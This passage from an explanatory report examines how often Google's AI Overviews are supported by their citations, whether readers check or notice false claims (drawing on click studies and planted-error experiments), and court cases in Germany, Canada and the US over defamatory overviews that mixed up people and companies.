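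The choice of grader can change HealthBench scores considerably. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different model to grade one of OpenAI's models on the same questions. The OpenAI model scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had published, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions.

### Why support was 57% here and 89% elsewhere

Xu and colleagues found support for 89.0% of claims in AI Overviews for trending searches. Google's overviews didn't necessarily get worse between the two studies, because the researchers measured different things:

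| | Trending searches | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical query | Sports or entertainment | A long question about a health problem |
| Unit checked | A single claim | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages that could count as support | Any page the overview cited | Only pages linked to that paragraph or bullet point |
| Statements without a link | Checked against all the cited pages | Left out of the rate |
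| Checker's agreement with people | 98 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

The correction closes about 10 points of the 42-point gap. Harder questions probably explain some of the rest, but there is little sign of a large effect. Within the health study, HallOumi accepted 52.2% of statements on the simplest questions, 46.3% on the most complex, and 49.9% on the shorter questions as a group. A trending search, such as one for the time of a match, may be simpler than any of these, so difficulty could have a larger effect between the two studies than within the health study.

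The treatment of sources could matter more. Suppose an overview gives a dose in one bullet point and links to a hospital's page that doesn't mention it, while the next bullet point links to a pharmacy's page that does. The rules for trending searches would count the dose as supported, but the rules for health questions would count it as unsupported. The human judges also followed the stricter rule, so the correction doesn't remove this difference.

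Other differences have the opposite effect. A paragraph in the health study passed if at least half of its factual sentences had support, so it could pass with an unsupported claim in it. The study also left out factual statements with no link, which made up 20.8% of everything in the overviews. Counting those as unsupported would have lowered the rate.

Agnoli and colleagues report that 67% of claims were supported in Oumi's trivia test, which used related software and was also limited to linked passages. Those questions had short, factual answers, yet the rate was much closer to the health study's than to 89%. This suggests that the method explains much of the gap. Agnoli and colleagues have published their data, so another team could check each statement against every page its overview cited and see how far the rate rises.

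The stricter figure is more useful to a reader who clicks the link beside a piece of medical advice, because it is an estimate of how often that page will support the advice. The 89% is closer to the chance that the information appears somewhere among all the links, and few people would read them all.

### Why accuracy was unrelated to support

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01, where 1 is perfect) between how closely overviews' medical answers followed their sources and the answers' combined score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without links scored 40.4% on average and those with links 39.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

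They suggest three possible explanations. The cited pages may be out of date or disagree with each other, so following them closely doesn't help. The model may rely mostly on what it learned in training, in which case the pages make little difference to its answer. Or the system may write the answer before looking for matching links, so the links don't show which pages it used.

The scoring may also explain part of the result. Most of the lost points were for missing content, and a support check covers only the statements an overview contains. An overview could follow its sources in every sentence and still lose most of its points by leaving out a warning. A better test of whether weak support is a sign of danger would be to compare support in overviews with and without one of the listed errors.

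An experiment could help to separate the explanations. Researchers would give the same model the same questions twice, once with retrieved pages and once without, and grade both sets of answers against the physicians' criteria:

- If the scores were about the same, the model would probably be answering largely from training.
- If they fell without the pages, retrieval would be helping, and the weak support would point to links attached to the wrong statements.
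- If they rose without the pages, the pages themselves would be the likely problem.

Only Google can turn retrieval off in AI Overviews. Outsiders could try the experiment on a public version of Gemini, but that version may behave differently from the customized model Google uses in Search.

Missing links make an overview harder to check, even if they don't predict a worse answer. Agnoli and colleagues sorted the questions by how much harm a poor answer could do, and 17.6% of overviews for the riskiest group had no links, compared with 6.4% for the least risky. Question length explains much of the gap, since the figures were 7.5% and 4.3% among the shorter questions. Someone who describes a worrying situation at length is therefore more likely to get advice without links.

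### Pregnancy and baby care

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, used questions closer to everyday searches. They selected 1,037 questions about pregnancy and baby care from a public collection of Bing searches. They added 471 variations on questions such as whether infants can have juice, some asking if it was safe and others if it was unsafe. When they entered all 1,508 into Google in April 2025, 84% produced an AI Overview.

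Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet for 322 searches. People compared the two answers and found them inconsistent in 32.3% of cases (given as 33% in the paper). Only 1.8%, or about six pairs, directly contradicted each other. Another 18.7% gave different numbers, such as for how long baby acne lasts, and 11.8% differed in other ways, such as the conditions attached to the advice.

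When an overview and a snippet disagree, the snippet may be the one that is wrong, so this figure is not an error rate for overviews. In one pair, the overview said feta cheese can be unsafe during pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among the safe dairy foods. Feta from unpasteurized milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage, so the overview gave the safer answer. In another pair, the overview said lunch meat is generally safe but recommended heating it, while the snippet said it isn't safe.

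Some of the differences in numbers are also minor. According to one answer, babies can start cereal at around six months, and according to the other, they can eat foods including cereal by seven or eight months. Both could be true. But Google's statement that overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets is less reassuring when the two disagree this often. Where they contradict each other, at least one contains bad advice, displayed at the top of the page.

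Hu and colleagues also found safeguards, their term for any suggestion to consult a health professional, in 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets. Google, however, has said that many of its health overviews advise people to seek expert help.

How much this matters depends on the question. A parent who asks when babies start to crawl doesn't need to be told to call a doctor, and a warning on every answer would soon become easy to ignore. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed list of questions that need such a warning. Overviews firmly recommended professional advice more often, in 13% to 21% of cases, on the questions the researchers had reworded to ask about safety and on the neutral versions of those questions. That is still low for questions such as whether a pregnant woman can take a particular medicine. The later study found a high rate of proper referrals in emergencies,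 which suggests that overviews do better when the danger is obvious from the question.

The researchers found some evidence that Google's filters work. The code of the results pages contained another 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of the hidden overviews were largely irrelevant to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews also disagreed with the featured snippet much more often, and many contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. A study of only the visible overviews would miss this filtering, although only the visible ones can mislead parents.

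## Whether readers notice the false part

Google puts links beside its summaries and tells users to check important information in more than one place. Critics say few people do, and a court has rejected the argument that readers can check for themselves. Both sides may be partly right, because readers can be able to check an answer and still see no reason to.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advice, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Someone in a hurry may doubt an answer and use it anyway, and someone who checks may miss the mistake. Most studies record only clicks or final decisions, so researchers usually have to guess whether anyone noticed an error.

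### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, is based on a month of browsing by 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link in the summary itself on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

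The 1% is a rough figure. The researchers didn't see the pages the participants saw. They ran the same searches again in April and recorded only the first three links in each summary, so they missed clicks on any others. They also credited the summary with every click on a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, even if the person had clicked the ordinary result.

Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. Searches that produce summaries do differ from others in length and wording. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) controlled for these differences and for each person's habits. The gap in clicks remained, though they warn that their data can't show that the summaries caused it.

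*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,065 American Chrome users installed an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, chosen at random. For another 374, it hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in each of these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining 295 people went to AI Mode for every search.

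On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people for whom the extension hid it. Those who saw the overview opened no outside page in 72% of these searches, compared with 54% for those who didn't. The groups showed no meaningful difference on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the drop. According to PPC Land, a June revision put the fall in clicks at 39.8%, up from 38% in the first version.

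The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page. When the overview was lower down, people clicked about as often as they did without one. This may be partly because Google puts overviews at the top for some kinds of searches and lower for others. The effect was also larger for people over 37 and for those who felt comfortable using AI tools.

Agarwal and Sen report in a later article that links inside the overviews attracted about 8% of all clicks. That is about 3 clicks per 100 overviews if the total covers only pages with an overview, or closer to 10 if it covers all results pages. Both figures are higher than Pew's 1 in 100, but in either case readers opened no sources for at least nine in ten overviews.

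After the two weeks, both groups gave nearly identical ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The overviews therefore brought no benefit or harm that people noticed. The ratings can't show whether anyone formed a false belief, because a person who doesn't know an answer was wrong has no reason to mark it down.

### Checking without a click

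A reader who doesn't click may still check the answer by searching again with different words, going straight to a website they trust, or asking someone. In Pew's data, the first two would appear as continuing to search and leaving Google for another site, but people also do both for many other reasons. Many answers aren't worth checking, since someone who wants to know how many cups are in a pint loses little by trusting the overview.

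People say they check much more often than the click figures suggest. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Three of the five researchers work for Google and the other two for the Ad Council, a nonprofit that makes public service advertising.

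The two results can both be true. The survey asked about generative AI in general, and many people use it for work, where a mistake can embarrass them. Someone who checks one answer in 30 can say they check some of the time. Some people may also have given the answer that made them look careful.

Distrust doesn't seem to lead to many clicks either. Kelley and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 46% of American adults who had seen AI summaries in search results said they didn't trust them.

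### Links make an answer more convincing

A link can make people trust an answer even if they never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in March 2024 with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, and others got random citations from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

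People trusted answers more when they had citations, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so they weren't ignoring the links altogether. The researchers counted moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address as a check, and people did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Opening and reading the page would have taken more effort, and these people knew they would have to rate each answer.

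People gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked answers they already doubted, and the experiment can't separate the two. People rarely checked random citations, but when they did, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be chance).

Google appears to add at least some links to AI Overviews after the model has written the text, so the linked pages may not support the claims. If a link raises readers' trust whether or not the page supports the claim, unsupported claims gain as much trust from links as supported ones.

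Summaries can also change opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Each kind of summary moved attitudes toward the side it stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Attitudes moved slightly further when the summary was at the top of the page rather than in the middle.

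The summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue. People who trusted AI more were also easier to persuade on several measures. But the experiment tested one-sided summaries, not false ones, so it doesn't show how many people would have spotted a mistake. It does show that people take in what they read in a summary, which has to happen before a false claim can mislead them.

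### Experiments with planted errors

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, came closer to testing that. They asked each of 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and gave them a working search page to find the answer. One group saw only ordinary results. A second group also saw an AI overview written by Google's Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the answer directly.

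Among people shown ordinary results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those shown the false overview. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would get about 50% right. Each group had fewer than 90 people, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 37 percentage points. People shown the false overview were about as confident in their answers as those shown ordinary results (5.27 and 5.33 on a seven-point scale).

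Accuracy also varied greatly by question. Across all the groups, 89.4% correctly answered that melatonin helps with jet lag, although the planted overview denied it. Only nine people got that question wrong, so even if all nine had seen the false overview, roughly two-thirds of the people who saw it would still have been right. Many had probably already heard of melatonin for jet lag, and the ordinary results would have supported that belief. Only 32.6% correctly answered that traction doesn't work. Across the three questions, the answer in the ordinary results' snippets was "yes" about twice as often as "no", and people much preferred to click on the "yes" results.

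People who opened at least one result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who opened none. This gap may not mean that opening pages helped, because people in the group without an overview opened results more often and had no false answer to mislead them, which would produce a gap on its own.

A third group saw the false overview along with a chatbot that taught people how to judge sources but refused to answer the medical question. In this group, 52.2% answered correctly, which wasn't clearly different from the share in the group with ordinary results. They chatted for about three minutes on average, which seems to have used up the time they might have spent checking results. Only 42.4% opened a result after chatting, compared with 64.2% of people who had the overview alone.

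The planted error in this experiment was the main answer. Search summaries often get the main point right and a detail wrong, which is probably harder to notice. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared small and large errors. Each of its 560 participants rated the accuracy of three true, three slightly false and three very false answers on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they rated true answers highest and very false ones lowest, so they could tell the difference to some degree.

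Some people also saw three Google results beside each answer, and others ran a search themselves. Both groups rated false answers, even slightly false ones, lower than people who saw no results did. Only those who searched for themselves also rated true answers higher. Results chosen in advance may therefore make people warier of false answers without helping them recognize true ones. However, these people knew they were judging accuracy, and someone looking up a dose or a train time may never ask whether the answer is true.

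*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants had to answer questions about a video with help from an AI assistant. When the assistant gave false but plausible answers, up to 51.3% of participants accepted them without looking at the video. Between 7.9% and 15.8% asked the assistant and then checked what it told them, depending on the version of the test. Participants' confidence hardly changed, staying at about 4.5 out of 5. But correct help raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points, so relying on the assistant was often sensible.

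### What has hardly been measured

In a 2023 experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people chose between cars using either ordinary search or a language model that sometimes got product details wrong. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, people were more satisfied with the language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions. The experiment also tested highlighting in the answers, and the review lists highlighting the parts a model is unsure of among the methods that have changed people's behavior.

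Highlighting uncertain claims would suit search summaries because it directs the reader to one doubtful claim among a dozen good ones. But it works only if the model is less confident where it is wrong. A confident error would be left unmarked and so look safer than if nothing were highlighted. The reviewers also doubt that organizations would choose to highlight their own uncertainty.

General warnings are easier to add but less effective. In one of the reviewed studies, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better. An AI Overview might carry a note that the answer could leave out exceptions for pregnancy or kidney disease, for example.

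All 18 studies in the review's table examine whether people relied on the AI, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. There seems to be no published count of how many readers catch one false claim in an otherwise accurate search summary. To measure this, researchers could give people a real task and a summary of about a dozen claims, with one false claim in half of the summaries. Afterward, participants would mark anything they thought was wrong. The summaries without errors are necessary because a reader who distrusts everything would mark the false claim too, along with many true ones.

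### What can give an error away

Some errors are much easier to notice than others, so a single detection rate would depend on which errors researchers planted. The examples below show what a reader would need to catch each kind.

| What reveals the error | Example | Why it often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Absurdity | Glue on pizza | Most false claims sound reasonable. |
| Prior knowledge | An outdated name for the pope | People usually search for things they don't know. |
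| Another result on the page | An overview and a snippet disagree about feta in pregnancy | The reader has to keep reading, and either one may be wrong. |
| A different answer on a second try | A chatbot's answer to the same question changes from day to day | The system may repeat the same mistake. |
| Only the cited page | Artemis II orbits the Moon | Few people open the page. |

Readers who already know a subject are well placed to notice false claims about it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes an expert on Italian comics who kept testing a chatbot until it made something up. The researchers checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which included at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as numbers that were slightly off or invented book titles attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user preferred the response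 with the most mistakes.

Professional training does not guarantee that readers will notice false claims. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees were only 55% accurate at detecting AI hallucinations, which is little better than guessing if half of the answers they judged were false.

Another result on the page can help readers notice a false claim only if it disagrees with the overview and they read it. Direct contradictions between overviews and featured snippets are rare, although the two often differ in smaller ways. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, the ordinary results for a treatment that doesn't work could wrongly favor it, as the overview did, so reading more of them might only have made people more confident in the false claim.

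Asking the same question again takes a few seconds, but it doesn't reliably protect readers from false claims. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which people became less confident when ChatGPT changed its answer or gave broken links, but still ended up agreeing with its wrong answers in nine cases and disagreeing in four. Repeating the question is also unlikely to reveal consistent errors. If a system gives the wrong version nine times in ten, someone who has just seen it has a 10% chance of getting a different answer on the second try.

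That leaves plausible claims that a cited page contradicts. Suppose an overview gives a museum's closing time as 6 p.m. and links to the museum's website, which lists 5 p.m. The overview would look the same if the website listed 6 p.m., so even a careful reader can't detect the error from the overview alone. The reader can only judge whether the time is likely, and 6 p.m. is a likely closing time for a museum.

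In the audit by Xu and colleagues, about one claim in 24 conflicted with a cited page. At that rate, checking every claim takes a lot of time for each conflict found, which helps to explain why people don't do it. It makes more sense to check only the claims that matter.

### Checking one health answer

In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head and got advice to keep the child awake.

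The parent should first pick out the claims that would change what they do. Whether children often bump their heads makes no difference to that, but advice to keep the child awake would affect how the family spends the next few hours. The overview's advice on when to call a doctor matters even more, so the parent should check that too.

Next, the parent opens the page linked to the claim and searches it for "awake" and "sleep". None of the cited pages gives the instruction. That doesn't prove it wrong, but the parent has no more reason to follow it than a stranger's suggestion. If the first page had mentioned it, the parent would still need to check that the page was about children and recent head injuries.

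The parent then reads the text around any matching passage for conditions that the overview dropped, such as ages, time limits, and wording like "if", "unless", "under" or "at least". A page might recommend watching the child at home only if certain symptoms are absent. An overview that repeated the advice to stay home but left out the symptoms would be dangerous, even though its source supported every sentence.

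Finally, the parent compares the claim with a health authority that the overview didn't cite, such as a national health service or a children's hospital. They may only need to scroll down, because Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews left out 55.6% of the top five ordinary results. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as Healthline, and less on academic and government sites. A second page that copied the first isn't independent. If the authority disagrees with the overview, the parent should follow the authority. If it doesn't cover the point, they can ask a nurse or pharmacist.

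These steps resemble SIFT, a method for judging online information that Bink and colleagues built into their teaching chatbot. The letters stand for stopping, investigating the source, finding better coverage, and tracing a claim to its original context.

The check covers only one or two claims out of about a dozen, so it misses errors elsewhere in the answer. It also relies on the parent to recognize which claim matters, and the parent can't pick out a warning that the overview omits. Reading the authority's page first and then looking for its main warnings in the overview would catch some omissions, but a parent who has read that page hardly needs the overview.

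The second step is impossible when an overview has no links, and overviews for the riskiest health questions lack them more often. The authority's page may be out of date or written for another country. The check also takes several minutes, which is a lot to ask of people who wanted a quick answer. One person who used the teaching chatbot complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". A parent whose child is hard to wake or keeps vomiting should skip the check and call for medical help.

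## False claims about real people and companies, and who answers for them

A false claim in a search summary can harm someone who never sees it. Customers may read that a firm runs scams, or employers that a man has a criminal record, and act on it without telling the firm or the man. Several people and companies have gone to court over such claims. In most of these cases, the damaging material was real but concerned someone else.

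### Two publishers and other firms' scams

In January 2026, a search for Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began "Yes". According to the overview, Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, was known for dubious business practices. A second search six days later produced a similar answer. The publishing house and a subsidiary asked for an injunction, and Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of it on May 28, in case 26 O 869/26.

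People didn't need to suspect the shop to make this search, because Google's own autocomplete offered the word "scam" after its name.

Some of the material behind the overviews was real. Both cited a law firm's article that warned about a different company and didn't mention the publishers. Customers had also complained on review sites about the publishers' subscriptions and service, and the overviews combined these complaints with the warning. The official German text, LG München I (2026), reproduces the second overview, which gives another firm's similar name as an alternative name for Verlagshaus24.

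The publishers had applied for an interim injunction, so they had to make their facts credible but didn't have to prove them at a full trial. The court treated the claims differently depending on the evidence:

| Claim in the overviews | What lay behind it | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| The publishers are connected with two other firms. | No linked page made the connection, and a sworn statement denied it. | Banned it as untrue |
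| The shop sends bills after phone calls that never took place. | The law firm's article about another company | Banned it as untrue |
| The publishers ignore letters and don't unlock digital content that customers have paid for. | Possibly customer reviews | Banned it because Google hadn't shown that it was true |
| The publishers are known for scams. | Mainly the supposed connection with the other firms | Banned it as an opinion based on a false fact |
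| The publishers work with a debt-collection agency. | Not established | Allowed it because the publishers hadn't shown that it was false |

Under German law, whoever spreads a factual claim that seriously damages a reputation has to prove it, and Google offered only anonymous reviews, so the third row doesn't mean that the publishers answer every letter. The claimed connection with the other firms is the best-established error, because the publishers produced sworn evidence against it and Google offered nothing specific in response.

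The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. A search on February 10 had still returned much the same text. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm. The court issued the injunction anyway, because Google hadn't signed a binding promise to stop and its system might produce the old claims again. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

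### A doctor and another professor's conviction

The Aachen case concerns Google's AI Mode. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the lawyer Pfitzer (2026) describes a doctor who was a professor and head physician at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On August 28, a colleague told him what Google returned for his name and the German word for "suspended from duty". The answer wrongly attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which involved another former university professor.

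The doctor wrote to Google the same day and explained the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter on September 15 also failed. On September 24 the Aachen regional court banned three versions of the text (case 8 O 268/26).

The evidence of a mix-up is strong. The doctor swore that the claims were false, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. They also thought Google could easily have checked, and wrote that it would have found the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

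That may be true in this case, but it would be risky as a general method, because a model that withdraws a claim whenever someone objects would also help people hide real criminal convictions. Comparing the answer with its source pages is safer.

### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada, learned in December 2025 that the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, had cancelled one of his concerts after reading an AI Overview about him. According to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM, MacIsaac says the overview contained false claims that he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. He has said the material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name.

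MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026. He argued that the overview was defectively designed and that Google knew, or should have known, that it could return false information. He also argued that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the claims, according to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*. His lawyers wrote that a court would award heavy punitive damages if a human spokesperson had made the same accusations for Google, and that using software should not reduce them.

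No judge considered these arguments. MacIsaac's side filed a notice on July 29 to end the suit (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). The notice gives no reason, and neither MacIsaac nor Google answered questions about it, so the withdrawal doesn't show whether they settled or whether his case was weak.

The evidence that the concert was cancelled doesn't depend on the lawsuit, since the First Nation publicly apologized to MacIsaac. The cancellation is one of the clearest examples of people acting on a false claim in an AI Overview. The organizers had good reason to take such a claim seriously and asked MacIsaac about it, but they still cancelled.

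### Why the Munich court held Google responsible

German courts distinguish between someone who makes a harmful statement and someone who only helps spread it. Search engines have usually fallen into the second group. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that a search engine has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. It reasoned that a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, and that a general duty to check every page would threaten search engines, without which nobody could use the web.

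Google relied on that ruling, but the Munich judges decided that an AI Overview is Google's own statement. The overviews answered "Yes", arranged the accusations under their own headings and added advice for customers, none of which came from the linked pages in that form. Above all, the judges wrote, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the links. They held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the system and only it could influence the algorithms.

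Some of the accusations may have come from real customer reviews, and Google argued that it had only passed them on. The court replied that Google had adopted those claims by putting them in its own words. If higher courts agree, Google could be liable even when an overview accurately paraphrases a false accusation that someone else published.

The judges then considered whether Google could have prevented the harm. A search company can't easily find out whether someone else's web page is true, but it can compare its own summary with its sources. Only Google can do this before the summary appears, though readers can do it afterward. In this case, the comparison would have shown that the law firm's article was about another company.

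The comparison is hard to automate because software that checks one sentence at a time can miss an identity mix-up. The court suggested that Google might have to check a statement only after a complaint, but it didn't need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. A duty limited to complaints would cost Google far less, but each false claim would stay online until the victim found it and complained.

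The argument that the web needs search engines didn't help Google either. The court observed that ordinary links already make the web usable and that people can search well without an overview.

Google also argued that readers can follow the links and know they shouldn't blindly trust AI. The court accepted that readers may be able to check, but held that someone can still be responsible for a statement that further research could disprove. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages. If a headline makes a complete claim, the publisher is liable for it even if the article inside says something different, because many people read only the headline. An overview can likewise be understood without its links, and the two in this case gave no indication that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every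 link.

They didn't cite research on readers' habits, but the evidence that few people open the links supports them. It is less clear what would happen if Google put a prominent warning in the overview itself. The court describes a menu on the page that readers have to click to open a box with further explanations.

Finally, the judges worried that victims would have nobody to sue. The publishers had no claim against the law firm, because it never accused them of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could also refuse to act whenever a falsehood took some work to prove. This is perhaps the court's most persuasive argument when a claim is fabricated. It is weaker when the claim is copied, because the victim can sue whoever wrote the original page, if that person can be found.

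Under strict liability, Google might withdraw accurate overviews about real fraudsters to avoid lawsuits, and people who search for a company's name and "scam" to protect themselves would lose those warnings. They would still see the ordinary results, including any articles by journalists or consumer groups. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that it had given nothing to support this.

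### Google's answer and its appeal

In a statement to The Decoder, reported in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google said that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate and that they are designed to "reflect the information that exists on the web". It added that overviews, like ordinary search results, can sometimes miss context or misread a page, and that "people can dig deeper and verify".

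The first point may be true, but high average accuracy doesn't correct a false statement about one company. The claim to reflect the web is a better defense when a page actually made the accusation. It doesn't fit here, because none of the linked pages connected the publishers to the other firms.

*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, June 12, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, which wasn't final at that point. There seems to have been no decision on an appeal since. The Aachen court nevertheless relied on the Munich reasoning in September and extended it to AI Mode.

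### Frankfurt and Hamm

In an earlier German case, plastic surgeons objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. The Frankfurt regional court rejected their application on September 10, 2025, finding that the text was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*.

The Frankfurt and Munich rulings don't contradict each other. The Frankfurt judges thought it "entirely possible" that an objectively wrong overview could be unlawful, but the surgeons hadn't shown them one. The two courts also applied different laws. The surgeons argued that Google was using its dominant position to obstruct them, while the publishers in Munich relied on a company's right to its reputation. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that the Frankfurt ruling allows other companies harmed by false AI texts to bring the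 same kind of claim as the surgeons.

The two courts read overviews differently. The Frankfurt court accepted a text that might have misled someone who read only part of it, because the full context corrected that impression. The Munich court held that material outside the overview could not make up for a false statement inside it. Both approaches can be right, since a reader has the whole overview on the screen but has to click to reach the sources.

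In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, an article on an Oxford law blog, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the same answer. Besides the Munich and Frankfurt cases, the article lists a Hamburg decision from September 2025 about a chatbot's fabricated claim and a ruling by the higher regional court in Hamm on May 12, 2026. The Hamm judges based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

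That appeal could give Germany's highest civil court its first chance to say who is responsible for AI-written answers. But a ruling on unfair competition wouldn't automatically settle cases about reputation, and "convergence" may be too strong a word while the main decisions are still open to appeal. After the Munich ruling and a further one in Berlin, the law firm Grunecker used the more cautious phrase "emerging debate" in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026).

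### Two American cases

In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements by its chatbots Bard, Gemini (Bard's successor) and Gemma. The case does not concern AI Overviews. Starbuck lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false reports of sexual assault allegations and a criminal record. He says the chatbots made up both the accusations and the sources they gave for them, which would make this fabrication rather than a mix-up with someone else.

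In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so the decision doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone. Google didn't argue that the statements were true, and for this motion it accepted that a chatbot's output can be defamatory.

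The standard is so generous that Adams allowed an allegation based on a Google chatbot's output about itself. According to Starbuck, the output included a statement that the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he can't claim the system habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on its output. The objection is strong, and the number shouldn't be used as evidence of how many people saw the claims, but Adams ruled that the parties can examine it later.

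Unlike the German publishers, Starbuck will also have to prove "actual malice", because both sides treat him as a public figure. He must show that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the risk. He says he warned Google repeatedly, including in two letters to its legal department before the 22 statements appeared. Adams found that these warnings could support his case, depending on what the letters said.

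Warnings to users may matter more in America too. Google argued that its disclaimers stop a reasonable person from believing the chatbot. OpenAI won a Georgia defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in 2025 partly on such grounds, but only after the court had evidence about which warnings users had seen. Adams had no such evidence and put off the question. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

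The other case does concern AI Overviews. Minnesota's attorney general had sued several solar companies, and an overview allegedly named Wolf River Electric as one of the defendants. The lawsuit was real, but Mealey's' *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) confirms that it was against other companies. Wolf River says that none of the pages Google cited reported that it had been sued.

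As in Munich, autocomplete may have made the problem worse. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Google suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. A customer who suspected nothing could have reached the false answer with one click.

Wolf River says one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of what Google showed, even after the chief executive explained that it was false. The company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones like it, because Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real financial losses. The cancelled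 contract should be fairly easy to verify, but the larger totals are harder because a solar company can lose business for many other reasons.

The litigation has so far been only about which court should hear the case. Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court, and Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. No judge appears to have ruled yet on whether the overview was defamatory or caused the losses.

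### How much court cases reveal about frequency

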